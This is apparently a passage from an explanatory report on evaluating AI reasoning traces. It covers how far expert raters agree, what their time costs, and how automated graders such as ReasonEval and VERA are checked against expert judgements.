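Cooper and colleagues tested how far discussion can bring experts into agreement about philosophical arguments, using 52 critiques from their LMCA dataset. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. After rating alone, they discussed their differences for seven to eight hours in two meetings, and for more time in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not because others disagreed.

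Cooper and colleagues measured how far ratings were from the group's final average, using a loss that combines all seven ratings of a critique, where 0 is a perfect match. The loss for the raters' original ratings was 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater, and for their final ratings it was 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a loss of 0.169.

Even before they talked, the raters were therefore closer to the group's view than GPT-5 was. The drop after discussion is harder to interpret because each person's final rating is part of the average it is compared with, which automatically makes the final differences smaller. People who work together may also defer to one another, regardless of their instructions.

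Some of the improvement came without discussion. Before the meetings, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings, and her difference from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best automated graders' ratings while rechecking, but the team felt that these ratings helped little compared with looking again.

Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a critique needs. Large gaps in the correctness rating often arose because a rater had estimated the share of true claims by eye and got it wrong, and these were easy to settle. Discussion brought nearly all the large disagreements down to 0.3 or less between any two raters.

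Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations of the text implausible. In another, some raters found a comparison between a person born without legs and a person whose government removed them much more compelling than others did. The third involved a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critic replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The raters could not agree on whether anyone making such a proposal would already have considered this objection, and their overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

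Discussion helps raters find mistakes, but their ratings are then no longer independent, so agreement measured afterwards is weak evidence of what another group of experts would decide. Abou-Bakr and colleagues calculated agreement before their two specialists settled on joint ratings, which is more informative. A tie-break can also settle a rating without showing that the outvoted rater made a mistake. In the German study, one more physician's rating settled 91.6% of 2,770 undecided answers this way.

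### Averaging several raters

When raters make independent errors, some score a trace too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel in the average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters when one rater has reliability *r*:

*R* = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5 and three raters, *R* = 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. This follows from the definition of the ICC. In the earlier example, the variance was 4 for the traces and 4 for each rater's errors. Averaging three raters divides the error variance by three, so *R* = 4 ÷ (4 + 4/3) = 0.75. Each additional rater raises *R* by less than the one before. Six raters would give 0.86, and twelve would give 0.92.

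Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, had five clinicians rate 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease. On the scale with the least agreement, the ICC was 0.552 for one clinician and 0.860 for the average of five. These figures fit the formula exactly, but they don't test it, because both were calculated from the same ratings using the same algebra. Reporting only the average would make the same raters seem to agree much more closely.

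The formula also works backwards, from an average to a single rater. The nephrologists' 0.36 is for the average of four raters, which implies about 0.12 for one. It would take the average of 22 such raters to reach 0.75.

All this assumes that the raters' errors are independent, but experts who trained together may make the same mistakes. Suppose a bias shared by every rater accounts for half of the error variance of 4. Comparing the raters would then give a reliability of 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 instead of 0.5, because the shared bias looks like agreement. With enough raters, the apparent reliability would approach 1, but only two-thirds of the variance in their average score (4 ÷ 6) would reflect the quality of the traces.

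Raters who share an answer key can agree even when the key is wrong. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, the lead researcher wrote the criteria, the cases and the correct labels, and a second rater applied those labels. The paper acknowledges that their agreement shows only that people can apply the rubric consistently, not that it is right.

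### Telling noise from real disagreement

Averaging experts' ratings works well against carelessness but does little to settle a dispute about what good reasoning is. Asking the same expert twice can help distinguish the two problems. The EngTrace experts each relabelled seven responses without seeing their earlier labels, and agreed with themselves at a kappa of 0.828. This is only slightly above the 0.781 between different experts labelling steps, so much of the disagreement between experts may have come from each expert's own inconsistency. The comparison is rough, since few responses were relabelled and the two figures are different kinds of kappa.

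Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for raters who were consistently strict or lenient. They analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether responses in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians hardly changed the disagreement rate.

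The criterion the physicians were applying explained another 15.8% of the variation, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remainder to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to random inconsistency. This overstates the noise, because their calculation doesn't separate out real differences in quality between responses. The published disagreement rate implies that differences between physicians judging the same case account for only about 60% of all the variation.

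The odds of disagreement between raters were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked necessary information or was ambiguously worded, but they hardly changed when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Evaluators may therefore be able to prevent some disputes by adding details such as the patient's age or medication to the question. The gain would be limited, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

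The three certified psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed in a way that more information might not resolve. They used the same rubric, but the intraclass correlation was below 0.3 on all eight factors. On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than they would have by chance. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and least about replies on attention disorders.

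In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings with different ideas of good care. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a reply to a suicidal person a 5 for keeping the conversation going, and another gives it a 1 for not directing the person to emergency help. The average is 3, a mediocre score that reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the separate ratings.

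The study had only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common each outlook is or whether a fourth psychiatrist would have had a different one. The raters also saw isolated replies, without the history they would have for a real patient. But the consistent differences and the interviews together are good evidence that the disagreement wasn't just carelessness. The HealthBench physicians may have differed less in strictness because they answered yes-or-no questions about specific criteria, which leave less room for a personal philosophy than a five-point quality scale.

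### The highest score a model can reach

If experts' ratings contain random errors, even a model with perfect judgement will not match them exactly. When the score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts', its expected value has a ceiling equal to the square root of the reliability of the experts' ratings. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the ceiling is about 0.71. Averaging the ratings of three such experts raises the reliability to 0.75 and the ceiling to 0.87. By this formula, Cooper and colleagues' estimated ceiling of 85 on LMCA corresponds to a reliability of about 0.72.

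If two experts' ratings each have a reliability of 0.5, they correlate at only 0.5 with each other, because both experts make errors. A perfect judge's ratings would correlate at 0.71 with either expert's. So a model that agrees with an expert as well as another expert does may still have plenty of room to improve, and a model that agrees better isn't necessarily a better judge than the experts.

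A similar calculation works for the first false step. Suppose each physicist finds the true step with the same probability, and two physicists who miss it never pick the same wrong one. Agreement of 0.434 then implies that each is right about 66% of the time, since the square root of 0.434 is about 0.66. A grader that always found the true step would match one physicist's labels on only about two-thirds of traces. This is a strong reason to settle disputed labels before scoring models against them, as Yeadon and colleagues did.

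When experts rate more carefully, a good judge can achieve a lower loss against their ratings. In the LMCA test, a judge who gave exactly the group's final average would have had a loss of 0.126 against Emery Cooper's first ratings, but only 0.079 against her rechecked ones. GPT-5's loss was 0.206 against her first ratings and 0.169 against the group's final average, so noise in one person's ratings explains only a small part of its apparent error.

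These ceilings hold only if the experts' errors are unpredictable. A model trained on one expert's ratings might learn that she dislikes long critiques or gives too little credit for examples. It could then score above the ceiling by copying her biases, without judging the arguments any better.

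## What expert rating costs

Reading time and pay usually make up most of the bill:

*cost of reading* = *traces* × *raters per trace* × *hours per reading* × *hourly pay*

Evaluators also pay for recruitment, training, a pilot, repeat ratings to check consistency, and adjudication, in which a senior person settles disagreements.

### How long experts take

According to Cooper and colleagues, a short philosophical critique in the LMCA dataset takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate, and longer texts take more. The 2025 version has 1,458 ratings. At 10 minutes each, they would have taken 243 hours, and Emery Cooper would have spent about 158 of those hours.

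Professional work takes much longer to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which models do tasks from 44 occupations and experts compare the results with a human professional's work. The experts judge finished products, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, not reasoning traces. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a given task. Professionals needed about 404 minutes to do a task, so a first comparison took over a quarter as long as the work itself.

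Each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, splits the work into smaller judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed nearly 61,000 of these, or about 327 per physician. Even at one minute each, the judgements would have taken the physicians more than 1,000 hours in total.

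Smaller teams can't always have experts read everything, which is why physicists labelled only 174 of the 237 solutions in the physics study. Yeadon and colleagues also needed many readings that never reached the final dataset. Two of their eight recruits dropped out during the pilot, and the other six did 108 pilot readings, more than half as many as the main study needed. The team later discarded questions that accounted for 12% of the traces physicists labelled in the main study.

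### What experts earn

Most published pay figures come from advertisements. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compiles rates from recruiters' public job boards, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report on what recruiters offer. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and grade AI models, and Prolific, a British platform for paid research, both state pay ranges in their advertisements for medical experts. DataAnnotation's *Train AI on Clinical Reasoning* and the job listing *Clinical AI Specialist* also give ranges. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* is a listing for a specialist, and Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* is one for junior staff. The figures in *What Doctors Are Earning to Train Medical AI* come from physicians who reported their own pay to Mozibox, a company that promotes medical work outside the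 clinic.

| Raters | Pay per hour | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | $180 | Average of 34 physicians' reports, 2025–2026 | Mozibox |
| Doctors and nurses | $37 to $180 | Lowest and highest median among 15 platforms, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Doctors | $130 to $170 | Advertised range, plus bonuses | Mercor |
| Doctors | $130 to $300 | Advertised range | *Clinical AI Specialist* |
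| Doctors | $80 to $150 | What researchers "tend to pay" | Prolific |
| Clinicians | $50 to $60 or more | Starting pay | DataAnnotation |
| Lawyers | $20 to $141 | Lowest and highest median among 11 platforms, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Civil rights lawyers | Up to $400 | Advertised rate, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Mathematicians and scientists | $90 | Median for jobs open to US residents, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
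| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Advertised rate, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Geophysicists | $80 to $90 | Mercor's advertised range, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Postgraduates and people with 2–3 years' experience | $50 to $60 | Advertised range | Mercor |

These figures are only a rough guide. Some of the jobs involve writing questions and model answers as well as grading, and platforms recruit in different countries. Pay also varies within a specialty. In Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*, an earlier set of 19 reports, one anaesthesiologist earned $185 an hour through Mercor and another $240 through its competitor Handshake.

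Averages across all fields are lower. Mercor claims an average of $86 an hour on its website, according to Angelo's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (2026). Ben's Bites' *A profile of Mercor* cites a Financial Times profile of the company that gives an average of $95, with up to $375 for radiologists.

Median wages are a poor basis for budgeting senior experts' time. Patwardhan and colleagues used the median wage for each occupation to estimate that a 109-minute review costs $86, or about $47 an hour. They acknowledge that experts as experienced as theirs probably cost more. At Mercor's rate of $86 an hour, the same review would cost about $156.

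### A budget for 200 traces

If three doctors read each of 200 traces and each reading takes 20 minutes, the work takes 200 hours in total. At $180 an hour, that costs $36,000.

The other work adds more than half as much again. In the table below, the pilot, the drop-outs, the share of discarded traces and the share of traces that need adjudication (18%) match those in the physics study. The other quantities are guesses.

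| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Main ratings | 200 traces × 3 raters × 20 minutes | 200 |
| Training | 8 recruits × 2 hours | 16 |
| Pilot | 6 raters × 18 traces × 20 minutes | 36 |
| Discarded traces | 28 traces × 3 raters × 20 minutes | 28 |
| Repeat ratings | 6 raters × 5 traces × 20 minutes | 10 |
| Adjudication | 36 traces × 40 minutes | 24 |
| Total | | 314 |

Recruiting and screening experts adds to the cost of their pay. For GDPval, experts needed at least four years of experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Many evaluators pay a recruiting company, such as Mercor, to find and screen raters. The investor-research site Sacra puts contractors' pay at 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, so clients pay roughly $1.43 to $1.67 for every dollar a contractor earns.

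| Raters | Pay per hour | 200 hours of reading | All 314 hours | All 314 hours through a recruiting company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | $90 | $18,000 | $28,300 | $40,400 to $47,100 |
| Lawyers | $141 | $28,200 | $44,300 | $63,200 to $73,800 |
| Doctors | $180 | $36,000 | $56,500 | $80,700 to $94,200 |
| Civil rights lawyers | $400 | $80,000 | $125,600 | $179,400 to $209,300 |

The last column assumes that Mercor's average share applies to every field. Even if that share is somewhat too high, a team that budgets only for the main ratings could easily run out of money halfway through.

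### Longer traces

If a rater needs 5 minutes to understand the question and 1.5 minutes to check each step, a ten-step trace takes 20 minutes. For 200 traces with three doctors each, the bill grows with length as follows:

| Steps per trace | Minutes per reading | Hours for 600 readings | Cost at $180 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | $36,000 |
| 40 | 65 | 650 | $117,000 |
| 100 | 155 | 1,550 | $279,000 |

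The real increase may be steeper, because a rater checking step 80 may have to go back to step 12. Raw traces take even longer. Just reading a 20,000-token trace, which is about 15,000 words, takes 75 minutes at 200 words a minute.

Rating time also depends on the scoring method. A rater looking for the first false step can stop there, so a 100-step trace with an error in step 5 takes about 12 minutes, while one with no errors takes the full 155. Better models write more error-free traces, so this kind of rating gets more expensive as models improve.

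### More traces or more raters per trace

With money for 600 readings, evaluators could have three experts read each of 200 traces or one expert read each of 600. If the aim is to estimate a model's average score, the second plan is better. For *n* traces with *k* raters each,

*variance of the average* = (*variance between traces* + *variance from raters* ÷ *k*) ÷ *n*

Adding traces reduces both parts of the sum, while adding raters per trace reduces only the second. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the variance is 4 between traces and 4 for each rater's errors. The standard error, the square root of the variance of the average, shows how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth.

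| Traces | Raters per trace | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.027 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.047 | 0.22 |

With one rater each, 300 traces would give the same precision as 200 traces with three, for half the reading.

The formula assumes that the traces are independent, but several solutions to the same question are not, because they share its difficulty. Yeadon and colleagues had three solutions per question, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions. Adding a new question therefore reduces the margin of error more than adding another solution to an old one.

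It also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If one strict expert reads everything, the average score will be too low however many traces there are, so evaluators should divide the traces among several experts. If they are comparing two models, each expert should read both models' answers to the same questions, so that strictness affects both scores equally.

Several raters per trace make sense when the score of each trace matters, for example because it will serve as the standard for testing automated graders. They also make sense when new questions are expensive. The number of raters that gives the most precision for the money is

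*k* = √((*cost of a new trace* ÷ *cost of a reading*) × (*variance from raters* ÷ *variance between traces*))

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project in which people earning $100 an hour took about two hours to answer each PhD-level biology question. If every new trace needs a two-hour reference solution, and a reading takes 20 minutes at the same pay, the solution costs six times as much as a reading. With equal variances, *k* is √6, or about 2.4, so two or three raters would be about right.

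### Cheaper arrangements

Comparing four plans for rating 200 traces, at 20 minutes each, shows how much evaluators can save. Senior doctors earn $180 an hour and juniors earn $55, the middle of the range in Mercor's junior listing. Juniors with enough medical training may cost more.

| Plan | Senior readings | Junior readings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seniors read every trace | 600 | 0 | $36,000 |
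| One senior reads every trace, and a second reads 40 | 240 | 0 | $14,400 |
| Two juniors read every trace, and a senior reads 40 disputed traces and 20 others | 60 | 400 | $10,900 |
| One junior reads every trace, and a senior reads 90 flagged traces and 20 others | 110 | 200 | $10,300 |

The simplest of these is to have a second expert rate only a sample of the traces. Cooper and colleagues did roughly this in 2025, when five people added 512 ratings to Cooper's 946. Double-rating a sample shows how far raters agree, but the scores for the other traces still reflect one expert's quirks. Evaluators need to choose the sample at random, because short or easy traces would make agreement look too good. A sample of forty traces also gives only a rough estimate of agreement. If the two experts agree on 85% of them, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

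If seniors review only the disputed traces, an error that both juniors miss goes uncaught, and the reported error rate is too low. This is likely if the juniors trained together. The 40 disputed traces in the table match the rate in the physics study, where two sets of labels disagreed on about a fifth of traces, but juniors might disagree more often.

Having a single junior screen traces for a senior causes a similar bias. Suppose 90 of the 200 traces are faulty, and the junior flags 60 of those and 30 sound ones. The senior confirms the 60, so the study reports an error rate of 30% when the true rate is 45%. Reading 20 of the 110 unflagged traces, chosen at random, would reveal the problem. About five should be faulty, which suggests that the junior missed nearly 30 in all.

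These two plans cost only about a quarter less than having one senior read everything and a second senior read a sample, because the juniors still have to read every trace. For that price, the second plan in the table seems best for most studies.

Pairwise choices, in which a rater picks the better of two traces, save effort because raters don't have to agree on what a 7 out of 10 means and need to read the question only once for both traces. But they still have to read two traces, and the result doesn't show whether either one is sound. The number of pairings can also grow quickly. Comparing seven models with each other takes 21 pairings, although GDPval needed only seven because it compared each model with the human professionals.

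Pairwise choices can also reward style. In GDPval, GPT-5 lost to the professionals mainly because of formatting errors. The comparisons were not fully blind, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert choosing between two traces might prefer the neater one, even when the other contains better reasoning.

### When the extra information is worth paying for

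Once an answer key exists, a program can check 200 final answers at almost no cost. Experts mainly add information about traces with right answers, since the key already identifies the traces with wrong ones.

Suppose a physicist earning $170 an hour had spent 20 minutes on each of the 154 physics solutions with a right answer. The reading would have cost about $8,700. If the physicist had found all 24 solutions with a false step, finding each one would have cost about $360. Only two of the 24 lacked a valid argument, so finding each of those would have cost about $4,400.

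Paying experts to check the reasoning is poor value if people want only the answers, but it may be worth the money if they plan to reuse the derivations. It is also better value where faulty reasoning is more common. In Zheng and colleagues' hardest set of mathematics problems, about half of the right answers had a faulty solution, so an expert would have read about two solutions for each faulty one found.

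Tasks without an answer key, such as writing a treatment plan or a legal argument, have no cheap score to compare with. Evaluators then have to judge whether the result could change a decision. A hospital choosing between two systems might reasonably spend $36,000 to find out which plans treatment more safely, but it would have little reason to if it had already ruled one out on price.

Evaluators who have an answer key but don't know how often right answers come with faulty reasoning can start with a small random sample. If a doctor reads 30 traces with right answers and finds no faulty reasoning, the true rate is probably below 10%, assuming the doctor missed nothing. At 20 minutes each, the reading takes ten hours and costs $1,800. If several of the 30 are faulty, there is a good case for paying experts to read more.

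## Automated graders checked against experts

An automated grader can score thousands of reasoning traces at little cost, but evaluators can't tell how far to trust those scores until experts have rated some of the same traces.

### Three kinds of grader

Many evaluators prompt a general-purpose language model with the question, the trace and a rubric. The physics study used graders of this kind to look for the first false step. Evaluators can change the rubric in minutes, but the grades depend on the model's ability in the subject.

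A process reward model is a language model trained on labelled reasoning steps, such as those in OpenAI's PRM800K, to score each step. Human labels are expensive, so one such model, Math-Shepherd, was trained on automatically generated labels instead. Each label was based on whether a model continuing from that step reached the right answer, which makes the labels noisy.

Other programs compute a score directly from the text, as do EngTrace's search for milestones and its check of printed arithmetic. ROSCOE converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the steps are to one another and to the question. These programs are cheap to run and consistent, but each detects only what its formula measures. For example, "The tank holds 80 litres" and "the tank holds 60 litres" score as almost identical on a measure of similarity, even though the quantities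 differ.

### How ReasonEval scores a step

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, built ReasonEval, a process reward model that gives each step two scores. They started with existing language models and replaced the final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs the probabilities that a step is correct and useful, that it is correct but makes no progress, and that it is incorrect. They then trained the models on PRM800K, whose positive, neutral and negative labels match these classes.

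*validity* = *p*(useful) + *p*(no progress)

*redundancy* = *p*(no progress)

A solution's validity is the lowest validity of any step, and its redundancy is the highest redundancy of any step. The table shows invented probabilities for the faulty solution to the tank problem, with an extra first line.

| Step | Useful | No progress | Incorrect | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tank can hold 240 litres. | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
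| A quarter of 240 is 80. | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 240 minus 80 is 180. | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 180 divided by 20 is 9, so nine minutes. | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The solution's validity is 0.08 and its redundancy is 0.88. In their tests, Xia and colleagues treated a validity below 0.5 as a sign of an error and a redundancy above 0.15 as a sign of padding, so this solution shows signs of both.

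Scoring a solution by its lowest step validity keeps many good steps from masking a bad one. If 19 steps have a validity of 0.98 and one has 0.08, the average is 0.94 but the lowest is 0.08. The researchers report that using the lowest validity worked much better than averaging. However, the figures they give for this method in the comparison are the ones they report elsewhere for single steps, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

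To test the grader, undergraduates with a solid mathematical background labelled 159 solutions, 83 with a false step and 76 without. All had the right final answer, so no grader could do well just by checking answers. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a grader gives a random sound solution a better score than a random faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5. The largest version of ReasonEval scored 0.908 and Math-Shepherd 0.773, while two ROSCOE measures scored 0.575 and 0.496. ReasonEval also did better than a prompted GPT-4 on this set, but only about as well on school word problems. It was much worse at detecting redundancy, with an AUC of 0.627, and Xia and colleagues suggest that redundancy is inherently ambiguous.

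They then used ReasonEval to estimate how often other models reached right answers through false steps. One version of the model WizardMath solved 31.0% of problems and another solved 18.7%, but the estimated shares of right answers with a false step were almost the same (16.7% and 16.5%). For two other models, people checked one solution per problem and found rates of 29.2% and 28.3%, close to ReasonEval's 29.8% and 31.3%. These matches support ReasonEval less than they seem to, because the researchers had used the human checks to help choose the cut-off, and because the rates could match even if ReasonEval and the people flagged different solutions.

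Researchers still use ReasonEval. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) reports its scores as evidence that a new training method shortens traces without making their steps less valid. But ReasonEval was trained on GPT-4's solutions to one collection of problems, and a grader can do worse on unfamiliar material. When Gull and colleagues tested three process reward models on engineering solutions, the best one ranked steps fairly well (an AUC of 0.825), but only about a quarter of the steps it flagged in solutions with right answers contained real errors.

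### Comparing a grader with experts

To validate a grader, evaluators need traces that nobody used to train it, write its prompt or choose its cut-off. At least two experts rate each trace, and the evaluators compare how closely the grader agrees with the experts to how closely the experts agree with each other on the same traces. If two physicians agree at a kappa of 0.50, a grader that agrees with each of them at 0.48 does about as well as another physician would. If the physicians agree at 0.85, the same grader does much worse than another physician would.

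*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared an automated grader with experts at choosing the better of two responses. In dietetics, experts agreed with one another 75% of the time and with the grader 64% of the time. In mental health, the figures were 72% and 60%. That grader is now old, and newer ones sometimes match experts. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled a sample of model outputs. Pairs of experts had kappas of 0.82 to 0.91 on whether an output was valid, and the paper's grader had a kappa of 0.82 with the experts' combined labels.

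That result is good, but it makes the grader look slightly better than it is, because combining labels removes some of the individual experts' errors. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, warns against using such a comparison to conclude that a grader is better than the experts. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of the 16 experts was only 0.158, while the grader's correlation with the average of all 16 was 0.715. A fairer comparison for the grader's figure is the correlation between one expert and the average of the other 15, which should be roughly 0.34 by the same reasoning as the Spearman-Brown formula.

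The grader still comes out ahead, but the correlation doesn't show that it was harsher than the experts on one dimension, averaging 3.50 out of 5 to their 4.59. Percentage agreement can mislead too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders and concluded that relying on percentage agreement makes graders routinely look better than they are.

Experts should finish rating before they see the grader's scores. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. If experts only confirm or correct the grader's scores, the measured agreement will be too high.

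The sample also has to be large enough. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared graders with a legal expert on 30 documents and found the agreement figures too uncertain to rely on. With 30 traces and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

### Checking right and wrong answers separately

A grader can agree well with experts overall without detecting any faulty reasoning behind right answers. In the physics study, a program that only compared answers would agree with the final labels on 213 of the 237 solutions, or 90%, with a kappa of 0.79. It would miss all 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step, and its kappa would be 0 among solutions with right answers.

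In a study by Gull and colleagues, experts judged whether each of 300 engineering responses was sound overall. The correctness of the final answer predicted their verdicts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.974. A grader could therefore have matched the experts closely just by checking final answers, so the researchers compared graders on individual steps and milestones instead.

Evaluators should report agreement separately for traces with right and wrong answers, and make sure the sample has enough faulty traces that reach right answers. A random sample of 50 physics solutions would contain only about five of these. Evaluators can search for more, or make some by planting errors in sound traces.

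### Planted errors in engineering solutions

Gull and colleagues planted one error in each of 120 clean engineering responses. In 60, they changed one digit of an intermediate result. In the other 60, they misstated a rule, formula or criterion and left every number unchanged, as with the inverted rule for hydraulic radius. They gave each of four graders the altered step and, separately, the original. An error counted as caught only if the grader flagged the altered step and not the original.

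| Grader | False rules caught | Changed digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 (no reply on 9) | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

None of the graders flagged an original step, so they were lenient rather than erratic. EngTrace's deterministic checks test only numbers and caught none of the false rules.

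These results may slightly understate the graders' ability. The numbers in the altered steps still followed the correct rule, so a reader could reasonably treat the false rule as a typo. The graders could also label a step "other" instead of a conceptual or calculation error, and counting that label as a catch raises the best result to 33 of 60. Some of these graders are no longer among the strongest models. But a student who learned the rule from such a solution would learn it wrongly, and even with "other" counted, the best grader missed nearly half of the errors.

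The researchers planted false rules because real ones were almost absent from their data. Experts had marked 178 flawed steps in responses with right answers, and 175 were calculation slips. Together, EngTrace's arithmetic check and a model that reviewed the remaining steps found only 36% of these flawed steps, and about 70% of their flags were correct. The current version of the arithmetic check finds 43% by itself, so the combined figure is probably somewhat higher now.

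Choosing a grader from a different developer did not solve the problem. Researchers often do this because a model may favour text from its own family. In one of the designs that Gull and colleagues tested, removing the grader related to the model under test hardly changed the scores. Each grader still accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it saw, excluding those written by one older model.

### Questions the grader cannot answer

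A grader that can't solve a problem may not recognise a wrong solution. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers and then judge models' responses to them. Including a smaller set of mathematics and reasoning questions, experts judged 1,200 responses. They were told to mark a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

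Five models then graded the same responses. The table shows the kappa between GPT-4o's grades and the experts' grades, split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly.

| What GPT-4o had for comparison | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| A worked answer by a person | 0.59 | 0.81 |

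The two groups of questions contain different mixes of right and wrong responses, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons between columns. On the questions GPT-4o failed, agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.81 when it received a correct answer. The main obstacle therefore seems to have been not knowing the answer, rather than the questions being harder for anyone to grade.

The reference answer has to be right. When the researchers altered references to make them wrong, graders tended to reject correct responses, much as the swapped answers misled graders in the physics study. Who wrote the reference mattered less, since references that GPT-4o wrote and people verified worked nearly as well as human ones. Unverified references are risky because 15 of the 40 model-written references in a widely used test were wrong or badly reasoned.

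Experts may therefore use their time better by writing reference answers than by grading. Each finance question and its answer took about an hour to write and check, but evaluators can reuse them for every model they test. With these reference answers, a small model with seven billion parameters agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without them.

All the graders in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Current models can answer far more questions, but the problem moves to harder ones, because evaluators most want help with questions at the limit of what models can do. A reference also helps a grader mainly to judge the final answer, and a grader that has one can still pass a false step on the way to a right answer.

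### Graders of reasoning about code

Traces about code often depend on facts outside the text, such as what a library function returns. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeRQ-Bench, a set of 732 traces from models that wrote code, summarised it or looked for bugs. Three experts labelled the reasoning in the summaries and bug reports as correct or incorrect. Before discussion, their kappas were 0.91 and 0.95. The labels for the other traces came from earlier work.

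The researchers applied three published graders and counted any score in the upper half of a grader's range as a pass. The graders were wrong in 1,069 of nearly 2,200 verdicts, about half. They passed roughly 63% of the faulty traces and failed 34% of the sound ones. A different cut-off would change the balance between these two errors, but measures that don't depend on a cut-off were also close to chance on most tasks.

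GPT-5.2 sorted the graders' mistakes by cause, and a manual check found its diagnosis valid in 61 of 65 cases. Many mistakes happened because the graders could not look up claims and accepted whatever sounded plausible. One grader, SocREval, wrote its own solution first and compared the trace to it. If both contained the same error, SocREval treated the error as correct, and 97% of the mistakes from this cause were missed errors. ReCEval used language tools built for ordinary prose, which misread statements about code, so it mostly rejected sound reasoning.

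Some mistakes came from how the graders combined step scores. ReCEval took the lowest score, so one misjudged step could give a sound trace a low score. CaSE averaged the scores, so a trace with a fatal error could still score well if its other steps were good. ReasonEval also takes the lowest score, so it has the same risk as ReCEval and works only if the scores for single steps are accurate.

Li and colleagues then built a grader called VERA that can search the web. It first rates the reasoning from 1 to 10 and converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. It then estimates how ambiguous the task is, *a*, and how well the reasoning handles the ambiguity, *h*. If *a* is at least 0.4 and *h* is below 0.5, it adds a negative correction:

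*correction* = *a* × (2*h* − 1)

A rating of 8 becomes 7/9, or 0.78. If the task is very ambiguous (*a* = 0.8) but the trace confidently assumes one reading (*h* = 0.25), the correction is −0.4 and the final score is 0.38.

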